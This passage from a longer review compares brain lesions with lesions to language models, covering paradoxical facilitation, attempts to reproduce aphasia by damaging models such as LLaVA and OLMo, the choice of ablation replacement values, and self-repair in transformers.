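Neurologists call improvement after brain damage *paradoxical functional facilitation*. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* reviews the classic experiments, in which damage to a cat's cortex impaired its visual attention and a second lesion, in the superior colliculus of the midbrain, reversed the loss. In a rare human case, damage to a patient's right parietal lobe caused neglect of the left side of space, and later damage to the left frontal lobe reversed it.

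One explanation is that brain areas inhibit one another. Suppose an area needs an activation above 2 to direct attention to the left. It normally receives 4 units of excitation and 1.5 of inhibition from a rival area, which leaves 2.5. A lesion that reduces the excitation to 3 leaves only 1.5, and the animal ignores the left. Destroying the rival area removes the inhibition and raises the activation to 3, so the animal attends to the left again.

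*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* found the same effect in a network of 19 units. The network's weights stayed fixed, so the improvement couldn't come from relearning. Simulated evolution had left the network with a harmful excitatory input, then added an inhibitory loop to cancel it instead of removing the input.

Disrupting the brain can also help healthy people. *Paradoxical Facilitation of Attention in Healthy Humans* (Fecteau, Pascual-Leone and Théoret, 2006) reviews studies in which magnetic pulses briefly disrupted one side of the brain and improved attention, as expected if the two hemispheres compete. In a study by Reverberi and colleagues, described in *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, 82 per cent of patients with damage to the lateral frontal lobe solved a matchstick puzzle that needs an unusual idea, compared with 43 per cent of healthy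 people. *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* lists reports of new artistic ability after stroke and in dementia, though doctors are more likely to report a surprising gain than its absence.

### What a gain says about the changed part

A large gain from random damage is good evidence that the rest of the system was already capable of the better performance. Noise carries no information about mathematics, so the noisy versions of Mistral Large must have used abilities the model already had. The evidence is weaker when a researcher picks the best of thousands of altered copies, because the examples used to choose among them add information about the task, and some copies do well by luck.

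A gain after damage doesn't show that the damaged part exists to hold performance back. The lateral frontal lobe may prevent people from solving a matchstick puzzle because it keeps them to the usual rules, which helps in most other situations. Or the damaged part may have no special connection with the task, as in OLMo, where altering almost any component had a similar effect.

A gain from boosting also does not show that the boosted weights store the ability. Doubling a task vector may strengthen a signal that calls on knowledge stored elsewhere, so removing the same weights could leave that knowledge intact but unused. Ilharco and colleagues compared the boosted weights with an equally large random change, which tests whether the direction of the change matters. Locating the knowledge takes a different experiment, such as removing the boosted weights and checking whether the ability returns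 by another route.

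## Lesioned language models compared with people who have aphasia

Researchers can test damaged networks and people with brain injuries more similarly on language than on any other ability. *Aphasia* is a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke, and neurologists have recorded its errors in detail since Broca's time. In the past two years, several research groups have damaged language models, given them versions of the clinical tests and compared their errors with those of patients. Some report a close match, while others find that damaged models mostly fail in ways that patients rarely do.

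### Types of aphasia and kinds of error

People with *Broca's aphasia* speak slowly and with effort, leaving out much of the grammar, but understand others relatively well. People with *Wernicke's aphasia* speak fluently, but much of what they say has little meaning, and they have trouble understanding others. *Bridging Brains and Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) quotes patients explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. One with Broca's aphasia began, "The the bread. Jams. Peanut butter." One with Wernicke's aphasia said, "She gets breasted food." Other types include anomic aphasia, which mainly makes it hard to find words, and global aphasia, a severe loss of nearly all language.

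Clinicians often assess aphasia with the Western Aphasia Battery, which tests spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming and gives an Aphasia Quotient from 0 to 100. A score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. In the Philadelphia Naming Test, a person names 175 pictures. To study longer speech, researchers use transcripts from AphasiaBank, an archive of recordings of people with and without aphasia doing the same tasks, such as retelling the story of Cinderella.

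Clinicians also classify each wrong answer. The examples below are for a picture of a butterfly:

| Error | How the answer relates to the right word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Related in meaning | "moth" |
| Formal | A real word with a similar sound | "buttercup" |
| Mixed | Related in both meaning and sound | "dragonfly" |
| Unrelated | A real word with neither relation | "hammer" |
| Neologism | Not a real word | "flitterfly" |
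| No response | Silence, a description or "I don't know" | |

Accuracy alone is a weak basis for comparing a model with a patient, because almost any kind of damage, if severe enough, will reduce a model to 60 per cent correct. Two patients can also have the same score and very different injuries. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) found in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* that stroke patients' errors of sound were associated with damage to an upper, or dorsal, language pathway that includes parts of the frontal lobe, while errors of meaning were associated with damage to a lower, or ventral, pathway through the temporal lobe. The kinds of error therefore give information about the injury that the total score does not.

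### Matching patients in picture naming

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave the Philadelphia test to LLaVA 1.6, a model with 13 billion weights that accepts images and text. They damaged one of its 40 language layers at a time and left the part that processes images intact, since aphasia usually spares the ability to recognise objects. They randomly chose between 10 and 100 per cent of the layer's units and multiplied each weight attached to those units by $1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.

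Noise this strong changes the sign of between 18 and 31 per cent of the affected weights. The average factor is 1, so the weights don't shrink on average, as they do after random cutting.

The researchers combined layer, share of units and noise level into 4,000 settings and ran each with 50 random draws. The intact model named 158 of the 175 pictures correctly, so they tested the damaged versions on those 158 and scaled the counts up to 175. For each of 278 patients, they then searched for a setting whose counts matched the patient's in seven categories (correct answers and the six kinds of error). A person's results vary from day to day, so they based the permitted difference on 156 people who had taken the test twice. They matched 79.5 per cent of patients in all seven categories and 97.8 per cent in at least six.

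A search this large could find matches by chance. If each setting had only a one in 1,000 chance of matching a given patient, and the settings were independent, at least one of the 4,000 would match 98 per cent of the time. The true figure is lower because neighbouring settings behave alike. The researchers' simulated baselines also indicated that chance overlap in the separate categories could not explain the matches. The result shows that noise in a general-purpose model can produce most patients' mixtures of naming errors, but not that a model matched to a patient on naming would share that patient's other difficulties.

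The exception was formal errors, which the model made far less often than the patients did. The patients made an average of 20 in 175 pictures, about 38 per cent of all the wrong answers they gave aloud. Fridriksson and colleagues, who used the same model, also found that it made few errors of sound. They point out that a language model picks ready-made tokens instead of assembling a word from its sounds, as a person does.

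A model could also match a patient's counts while failing on entirely different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, therefore compared the pictures one by one. They used the same model and noise, about 37 million naming attempts, and 88 patients who had taken the test over 1,007 sessions in total. For each picture, they calculated how often the patients and the damaged model made each kind of error, then correlated the two sets of rates. They also split invented words into *nonwords*, which resemble the target, and neologisms, which do not, giving eight categories.

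Before looking at the results, the researchers made a prediction based on LLaVA's design. Many words compete to be the model's answer, but it has no stage that assembles sounds. Word-choice errors should therefore occur on the same pictures for the model and the patients, while formal errors and neologisms should not. Six error categories had correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The correlations for formal errors and neologisms were 0.11 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

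Correlations of 0.32 to 0.50 mean that the model's ranking of pictures accounts for roughly 10 to 25 per cent of the variation in the patients' ranking. Some of that agreement could come from word frequency, because rare words are hard for patients and may be hard for a damaged model too. In Bullinaria's networks, frequent items survived longest. The results also separate sound from meaning less cleanly than the main claim suggests. Nonwords resemble the target in sound by definition, yet the model's nonword errors matched the patients'. The researchers had listed nonwords as ambiguous in advance, so this doesn't contradict their prediction, but it leaves only two categories to support the claim about sound.

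### Predicting a brain lesion from a model's errors

Fridriksson and colleagues tried to link LLaVA's errors to locations in the brain. Their research group also produced the two naming studies and drew patients from the same centre for all three papers, so the papers do not independently confirm one another.

The researchers started with stroke patients, 214 for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. For each of 24 language regions, they fitted a linear model to predict the amount of damage from the proportion of each kind of error a patient made. In patients left out of the fitting, the models explained at most 26 per cent of the variation in damage to any region.

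The researchers then made 7,200 damaged copies of LLaVA's language model, varying the layer they damaged, the share of units affected and the noise. They discarded copies that made almost no errors, almost never answered, or made nearly all their errors in one category. That left 1,987 copies for naming and 2,228 for sentence completion. The linear model predicted a brain lesion from each remaining copy's errors. The researchers compared this prediction with the average real lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the copy's, and with the lesions of five patients drawn at random.

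The similar patients gave the better match in 67 per cent of the naming conditions and 68 per cent of the sentence-completion conditions, where chance would give about 50 per cent. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

The test shows little about how the language model is organised, because the linear model had learned the connection between errors and lesions from these same patients. It would predict a lesion even for a plausible set of error proportions invented by hand, and patients with similar proportions would tend to have a lesion of that kind. A damaged copy of LLaVA supplies only the proportions. Fridriksson and colleagues accept part of this objection. In their results, errors of meaning pointed to the ventral pathway and errors of sound to the dorsal one, and they note that this division may come from the patients' data.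 Two of the researchers have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the method.

Similar labels can describe different failures, as the paper also acknowledges. A patient who gives no response is often trying to find a word. The damaged model stopped responding mainly under extreme noise, which suggests that its ability to generate text had collapsed.

### Damaging the parts linked to one type

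Other researchers have tried to produce a particular type of aphasia by choosing which parts of a model to damage. Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, compared a Chinese model with 51 Mandarin-speaking patients who had described the same picture of a kitchen scene. They disabled the most influential 1 per cent of weights in each of 224 weight matrices. They classified the results using two automatic scores of text similarity, one based on shared words and the other on similar meanings.

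By these scores, damage in 16 matrices gave output like Broca's aphasia, damage in five gave output like Wernicke's, and damage in three gave output like global aphasia. Wang and Li concluded that Broca's aphasia was the hardest to simulate, because it took damage in the most places. That follows only if all 16 matrices had to be damaged together. If damaging any one of them was enough, Broca's aphasia would probably be the easiest to simulate.

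The three "global" lesions made the model print random symbols such as "t-000}". People with global aphasia say very little, but they don't produce strings like this. A method that assigns every output to the nearest group of patients has no category for output that no patient would produce.

Wang, Sun and colleagues chose which parts of a model to damage based on their function. They used OLMoE, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer has 64 small feed-forward networks ("experts") and a router picks eight of them for each token. They damaged each of the 1,024 experts one at a time and measured the effect on a test of grammar and a test of sentence meaning. Then they damaged groups of the experts that mattered most for each test, leaving out four that mattered a lot for both.

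Damaging the top 10 per cent of the grammar experts reduced accuracy from 75.4 to 57.4 per cent on a test where guessing gives 50. When asked about the sandwich, this model wrote "make of a classic classic classic classic classic peanut butter and jelly sandwich". Wang, Sun and colleagues compare this with the halting repetition of the patient with Broca's aphasia. The resemblance is loose, because the patient kept the important nouns and lost the grammar around them, while the model got stuck on an adjective and then finished the phrase correctly. With 20 per cent of the meaning experts damaged, the model wrote about "the process of a process", which is closer to the fluent but empty speech of Wernicke's aphasia.

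The same researchers also simulated therapy. They froze the damaged experts and trained the remaining ones on everyday conversations, which restored 44 per cent of the loss in the grammar score and 25 per cent of the loss in the meaning score. Training directly on grammar questions raised the grammar score to 98.9 per cent, well above the intact model's. That gain looks more like the result of practising for the test than the recovery of a lost ability.

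In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) extended the work to OLMo, a similar model without experts, and compared two kinds of lesion. One sets a unit's output to zero. The other replaces the unit's weights with random numbers, so it stays active but sends a meaningless signal. In the OLMoE work, the researchers had argued that random weights are closer to brain injury, because damaged regions often remain active without doing their job. Tissue destroyed by a stroke is more like a unit set to zero.

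To find units linked to each type of aphasia, the researchers trained the models further on transcripts from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked the units by how much they contributed to this training. They then damaged between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the units and tested the models on the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery that work in text. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, barely above the cut-off for aphasia. Scores fell as the damage grew, and damaging the linked units lowered them more than damaging the same number of randomly chosen units. The researchers report this difference for both kinds of lesion, but their main curves are for the random-weight lesions.

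The units that contribute most to learning patients' speech may be influential in general, so lesioning them would do more harm than lesioning random units, whatever their function. Units ranked the same way on healthy speech would be a fairer comparison. The Aphasia Quotient measures severity, so a lower score doesn't show which type of aphasia a model has. The evidence for type is mostly a few sample answers. Asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with the Broca lesion answered "Yes", and OLMo with the Wernicke lesion answered "You are not an AI model."

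### Telling aphasia from gibberish

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem that random symbols posed for Wang and Li. The researchers trained a classifier on AphasiaBank transcripts and 259 examples of "model scrambles", such as endless loops and stray brackets. It sorts text into five classes: healthy speech, conduction or anomic aphasia, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and scrambles. Conduction aphasia, which mainly affects repetition, shares a class with anomic aphasia because the two are hard to tell apart in free speech. The classifier correctly labelled 83 per cent of transcripts that were not used to train it.

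The researchers used the classifier to choose which attention heads to disable. They disabled each head alone and ranked the heads by how much the classifier's probability for the target type rose. Then they disabled heads together in that order until the probability passed one half, and restored every head that wasn't needed for the effect. They tested 42 settings, each combining one of seven models, one of two tasks (Cinderella or the sandwich) and one of three targets (any aphasia, Broca's or Wernicke's). The search reached the target in 38 settings and produced scrambled text in the other four. Six methods guided by text statistics, including the one Wang and Li used, each succeeded in 2 to 10 settings.

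The comparison favours the classifier, which was used both to guide the search and to measure its success. However, human experts agreed with its label on 90 per cent of the damaged models' answers, so the search did more than exploit the classifier's mistakes.

The more serious weakness is that the same lesions rarely produced the intended type of aphasia on new prompts. They still damaged language. On 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition, the damaged models typically got 4 right, compared with 8.5 for the intact ones. But only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. A lesion chosen to make a model retell Cinderella like a patient with Broca's aphasia did not make it describe a sandwich that way, whereas a patient's type of aphasia carries over from one conversation to the next.

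The lesions were also fragile. In a typical lesion, restoring any one of 83 per cent of the heads removed the target type of aphasia, but only 13 per cent of the resulting answers read as healthy speech, and 80 per cent were scrambles. The aphasia-like answers seem to depend on an exact combination of missing heads, and similar combinations mostly produce nonsense. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions typically shared 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion, so there was little sign of separate parts for grammar and meaning.

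### Steering a model into aphasia and back

The same researchers also tried activation steering. They had each model read transcripts of patients with one type of aphasia and of healthy speakers, recorded the average state of the residual stream for each group, and subtracted the healthy average from the patients'. Adding a scaled version of this difference to the residual stream pushed the model towards speaking like the patients.

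Unlike the lesions, steering carried over to new prompts. When the same models answered new prompts, the classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 steered answers and in 1 of 139 answers after lesions. At least one of two experts recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it, and in only 13 of 77 answers steered towards Wernicke's.

The difference makes sense if steering produces an imitation. The added direction summarises how patients' transcripts differ from healthy ones, so it pushes the model toward writing that kind of text, much as a prompt that describes the model as drunk does, without any part of the model having to fail. Steering is therefore good evidence that a model can represent the style of aphasic speech, but weak evidence about what happens when its parts break.

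The researchers also tested whether steering could reverse a lesion. If $h$ is the state of the stream and $\hat v$ is the aphasia direction scaled to length 1, they replaced $h$ with

$$h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

after every layer. This removes whatever part of the state lies along the aphasia direction. For example, if the state is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the new state is (0, 4). The procedure removed the target type from 53 of 54 lesioned answers, but 52 of those 53 became scrambles. Removing a random direction worked almost as often, in 50 or 51 cases. Almost any further disturbance moved the model away from the aphasia-like answer, and almost none of it restored normal speech.

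### Damage without a target

Roll and colleagues zeroed weights at random in each kind of matrix and recorded the resulting errors, rather than searching for lesions that resemble aphasia. They scored responses with the Text Aphasia Battery, a test for systems that only read and write. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each response for symptoms such as unclear meaning or missing function words. It also scored 6,000 responses from AphasiaBank.

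All the symptoms they tested for appeared in the models, but at very different rates:

| Symptom | AphasiaBank responses | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The models' averages include many lesions that did little harm, which lowers the rates in the last column. That may explain part of the gap in unclear meaning, but it can't explain why the models repeated themselves four times as often as the people did.

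Symptoms also cluster in patients, which is why doctors distinguish types of aphasia. Speech specialists labelled 306 human texts and 255 texts from models. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three pairs in the models' texts. Fifty of the human texts fitted the pattern of a classical type of aphasia, but none of the models' texts did.

Roll and colleagues found that damage to feed-forward matrices led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention matrices led more often to problems with fluency and sound. The difference was modest. At least one symptom appeared in 59 per cent of responses after feed-forward damage and 57 per cent after attention damage, and the symptom profiles differed by 3.7 percentage points on a measure that combines all the symptoms.

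The effects also depended on which layers were damaged. Problems with grammar and meaning came mostly from damage in the early layers, while problems with fluency and sound peaked when the damage was about 60 per cent of the way through the network. Damage in the last 30 per cent had almost no effect. Fridriksson and colleagues found nearly the reverse for early damage in LLaVA, where the first five of 40 layers were relatively robust and errors of meaning peaked with damage in layers 8 to 20. The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of damage, so neither shows in general which layers handle which part of language.

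### Finding a model's language units

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain with a *localiser*, a short test that compares brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to language models. They presented 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, each 12 words long, and recorded every number in the residual stream after each layer, which gives 131,072 units in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They counted the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to sentences over made-up words as the model's language units.

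They then set the language units to zero in ten models and compared this with zeroing the same number of random units. Given the opening "The quick brown fox", most models with random lesions continued "jumps over the lazy dog", as the intact models did. Mistral-7B without its language units wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Zeroing the language units noticeably lowered scores on three sets of language tests even when they made up only 0.125 per cent of a model's units, while random lesions of that size had very little effect.

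The selected units also behaved somewhat like language areas in the brain. They responded more to sentences than to scrambled words, and more to ordinary language than to equations or computer code. But when AlKhamissi and colleagues used localisers for demanding reasoning and for understanding other people's beliefs, they found specialised units in only some of the models.

People with damage confined to the brain's language areas, however, can often still do arithmetic and reason, even when their language is severely impaired. The model lesions did not reproduce this key finding. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a language model without its language units can't process the question, so it fails every task given in words. Its output also looks like gibberish rather than aphasia. The localiser therefore finds units that matter a great deal to the model, but the lesions can't show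 that these units serve only language.

Yang, Guan and colleagues checked their naming experiment by using their own localiser to find the units that responded most during picture naming, then restricting the noise to those units. The share of patients they matched changed by only about one percentage point, so targeting the relevant units made no clear difference to how closely the model resembled patients in that experiment.

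### Why the findings disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers searched for a resemblance. Yang, Guan and colleagues searched 4,000 settings for the best match to each patient, and the classifier-guided search fitted each lesion to one answer. Roll and colleagues described the typical effects of a broad range of damage, but they also found that some lesions resembled some types of aphasia when they deliberately looked for matches. Both sets of findings can be right, because searches show that a human-like pattern is possible, while the unselected lesions suggest that it is uncommon.

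Scoring also affects the comparison. A naming test calls for one word, so a model has little room to fall into a loop, and a meaningless string of letters counts as a neologism, a recognised symptom of aphasia. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues measured how the model's probabilities were spread over its vocabulary when it made each kind of error. The spread was nearly even before a neologism, as it would be if the model were picking tokens almost at random. This suggests that many of these neologisms were closer to gibberish than to a patient's invented word.

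Longer texts expose loops, but the number of loops also depends on how each word is chosen from the model's predictions. Roll and colleagues always took the most probable next token. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, the researchers added a penalty for repeating tokens, because without it some of the models looped even when intact. The 43 per cent rate of repetition loops therefore partly reflects how the text was generated. Roll and colleagues found that the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage remained when they suppressed repetition, but which symptoms occurred together depended on the method.

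The choice of scorer also adds uncertainty. Of the 77 steered answers that experts judged to be scrambles, the five-way classifier gave the same label to 51, and a general language model used as a judge did so for only 23. Roll and colleagues also used a language model for scoring, but it labelled separate symptoms instead of types, and a second scoring model produced the same broad contrast.

The kind of damage probably matters more than model size. Roll and colleagues mainly tested models with about a billion weights, and LLaVA has 13 billion. In a model with 7 billion, they found that zeroing parts of one layer caused no detectable symptoms, and that they had to damage several layers at once. But the classifier-guided search found aphasia-like lesions in all 11 models it covered, from 0.8 to 13 billion weights. Zeroing a matrix removes a contribution to the residual stream, while strong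 noise throughout a layer adds large, wrong numbers to it, which is why damage to a single layer could silence LLaVA.

Predicting new symptoms would be a harder test than matching known ones. The stroke patients in the study by Fridriksson and colleagues took both the naming test and the Western Aphasia Battery. Researchers could choose the noise setting that best matches a patient's naming errors, then check whether the same damaged model also makes that patient's errors when completing sentences. If it predicted those errors better than a model matched only on overall severity, the resemblance would extend beyond the naming test.

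## Compensation, abnormal activity and the choice of controls

The aphasia studies disabled parts of language models by setting them to zero, adding strong noise to their weights or replacing those weights with random numbers. All of these methods remove the part's contribution, but they also send unusual values to later layers, which can cause a deficit that has little to do with the missing part. The rest of the network may also compensate for a real loss and hide it. A score after damage can therefore overstate or understate what the damaged part did.

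### What replaces the missing part

Each layer of a transformer receives a number from every unit that feeds it, so an experimenter who removes a unit must choose a number to replace its output. Zero is a common choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect zero to be a unit's neutral state. If a unit's activation is between 4 and 6 on every text, training has not prepared the next layer to receive a 0 from it.

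*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the harm from ablation into two kinds. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the part carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the effect of the replacement value, which can make the model process the sentence as if it were a different one, or push the later layers into a state that no training text produced.

They train the replacement, keeping the rest of the model fixed and searching for the constant that harms task performance least. Every replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes the same information, which is everything the part carried about that input. If one of them does more harm than the best constant, the excess must therefore come from spoofing.

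Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They replaced each attention head and feed-forward block in turn. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared replacements on a larger scale in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. In Mistral 7B, they replaced a random half of the numbers entering the attention layers' output matrices. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60.1 per cent of the time.

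| Replacement value | GPT-2 Small: harm relative to the best constant (median part) | Mistral 7B: correct predictions with half the units replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 48.0% |
| The unit's average | 3.0 times | 49.7% |
| Its value on another input | 5.6 times | 17.9 to 27.0% |
| Its most common value | Not tested | 51.3% |
| The best constant | 1 | Not tested |

By this measure, about 89 per cent of the harm from zeroing a typical part of GPT-2 Small was spoofing. Li and Janson also ranked the parts using a more careful method, which replaces a part's value with the value it has when the same sentence contains different names. The rank correlation with this method was 0.59 for zeroing and 0.91 for the best constant.

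In Mistral, however, replacing activations with zero did almost as well as replacing them with their average. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most of the units they studied have activations centred on zero, so zero is close to their usual value. For "another input", Li and Janson used inputs from the same task, while Pochinkov and colleagues used random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. No method was best everywhere. When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced 90 per cent of the units in another model, RoBERTa, zero gave 11.2 per cent correct and the most common value only 6.4 per cent.

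Replacing a part's output with the best constant can also make the part look less important than it is. If a unit adds the same useful number on every input, a constant can replace it perfectly. Only zeroing the unit, or otherwise moving its output away from the usual value, would show that the model needs that number.

### Lesions as uncontrolled doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express these replacements on one scale. They gave four language models pairs of statements that differed in one fact, so that one was true and the other false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. If such a neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, a replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose of

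$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

This λ is unrelated to the factor on a task vector. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference in its value between true and false statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it has on the partner statement.

Suppose the neuron is at 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Setting it to 2 gives the true statement a dose of 0, which cleanly removes the signal. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, so the later layers receive a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. If the two values are 2.1 and 1.9, zeroing gives a dose of −20. An experimenter who zeroes the neuron on many statements therefore gives doses that vary from one statement to the next, without choosing them. Setting the neuron to its average value has the same problem, because the average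 is near the midpoint for the pairs as a whole but not for each one.

Abnormal activity isn't always harmful. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found abnormal activity after a wide range of interventions. It classes the activity as harmless if the unusual part of the signal does not affect the later layers, and as *pernicious* if the signal activates a hidden pathway that the model does not normally use, because that pathway can produce the behaviour the researcher predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that such cases are hard to detect in a real network, where nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

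### Sudden silencing and lasting lesions in the brain

Damage to one area of a brain can also disturb distant, intact areas, an effect called *diaschisis*. According to *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, it occurs even between areas with no direct connection.

Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how Bence Ölveczky's group trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern, then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons, into the area of motor cortex that controls the paw. The rats could no longer do the task. One injection accidentally damaged a rat's cortex, so the researchers permanently destroyed that area to see whether the result would be the same. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, without having practised since the damage.

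*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) followed this up in rats and songbirds. Briefly silencing a small area called Nif severely degraded a bird's courtship song, but birds recovered their song without help after permanent lesions of Nif. Silencing Nif disturbed HVC, an area that receives input from Nif and controls song. After a lesion, HVC returned to normal within days as its neurons adjusted their own activity. The song had degraded because HVC suddenly lost its usual input, so the effect of silencing Nif didn't show that Nif stored the song.

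Recovery by itself is also ambiguous. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations* gives two explanations for it: the damaged area may never have been directly involved, or another area may have taken over its work. Otchy and colleagues could support the first explanation for Nif because they also studied HVC, the area downstream of it.

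A lesion to a network with fixed weights is more like the muscimol injection than like a stroke, because the experimenter tests the network at once and its later layers never adjust to the missing input. A severe deficit after zeroing is therefore weaker evidence than a deficit that a patient still has a year after a stroke. Replacing the part's output with its average or with the best constant reduces this problem without any adaptation, by keeping the input to later layers close to normal.

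### A main part and its backup

Compensation causes the opposite error, in which a part looks unimportant because something else takes over its function. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two parts. The main part normally outputs 1, and the backup outputs max(0, 1 − main), so the backup makes up any shortfall.

| Condition | Main part | Backup | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
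| Main part removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main part removed, backup frozen at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either part alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both destroys the output. The last row shows that holding the backup at the value it had in the intact network also exposes the main part's role.

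A backup also changes the shape of a dose-response curve. If an experimenter multiplies both parts' outputs by α, the main part gives α, the backup gives α(1 − α), and the total is 2α − α². At α = 0.8 the total is 0.96, compared with 0.8 from the main part alone, and at α = 0.5 it is 0.75, compared with 0.5. A network with backups can therefore look insensitive to mild shrinking and then decline faster with further shrinking.

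Eye movements provide a similar case in the brain. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter* reports that an animal that permanently loses either area has only temporary trouble making rapid eye movements, while an animal that loses both has lasting trouble. The surviving area therefore takes time to compensate fully, whereas the backup in the example works instantly.

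### Self-repair in language models

Language models compensate within a single pass through the network, with no change to their weights. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred token. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

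For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The attention response was more important after damage to early layers, and by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of the response came from the feed-forward layers.

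One earlier suggestion was that models learn to compensate because of *dropout*, a training method that switches off units at random. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model also compensates and was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in many later layers in models of several families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

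Part of the repair doesn't come from any backup at all. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation leaves everything else slightly larger. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the lesion, the change in the score of the correct token is

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

If the score is 15, the head added 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in size hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure. For one head they examined closely, the ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of the relevant tokens when they used values from other text as the replacement, 99 per cent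 with the average and 100 per cent with zero. The replacement method therefore affects the apparent compensation as well as the apparent damage.

They also found neurons that partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few such neurons did much of the repair on any one token, but different neurons did this in different texts. In the case they studied, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

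### Backups that switch on, or opposition that stops

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation works like this cancelling neuron. In their account, nothing detects the damage. Some parts always oppose a signal, and their opposition weakens when the signal does. If so, a part's contribution to the verdict should follow a straight line as the dose changes:

$$E(\lambda) = b + g\,\lambda$$

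For example, a part with $b = 1$ and $g = -3$ contributes −2 in the intact model (λ = 1) and +1 when the signal is gone (λ = 0). An experimenter who tested only those two points might think the part had switched on to compensate for the loss.

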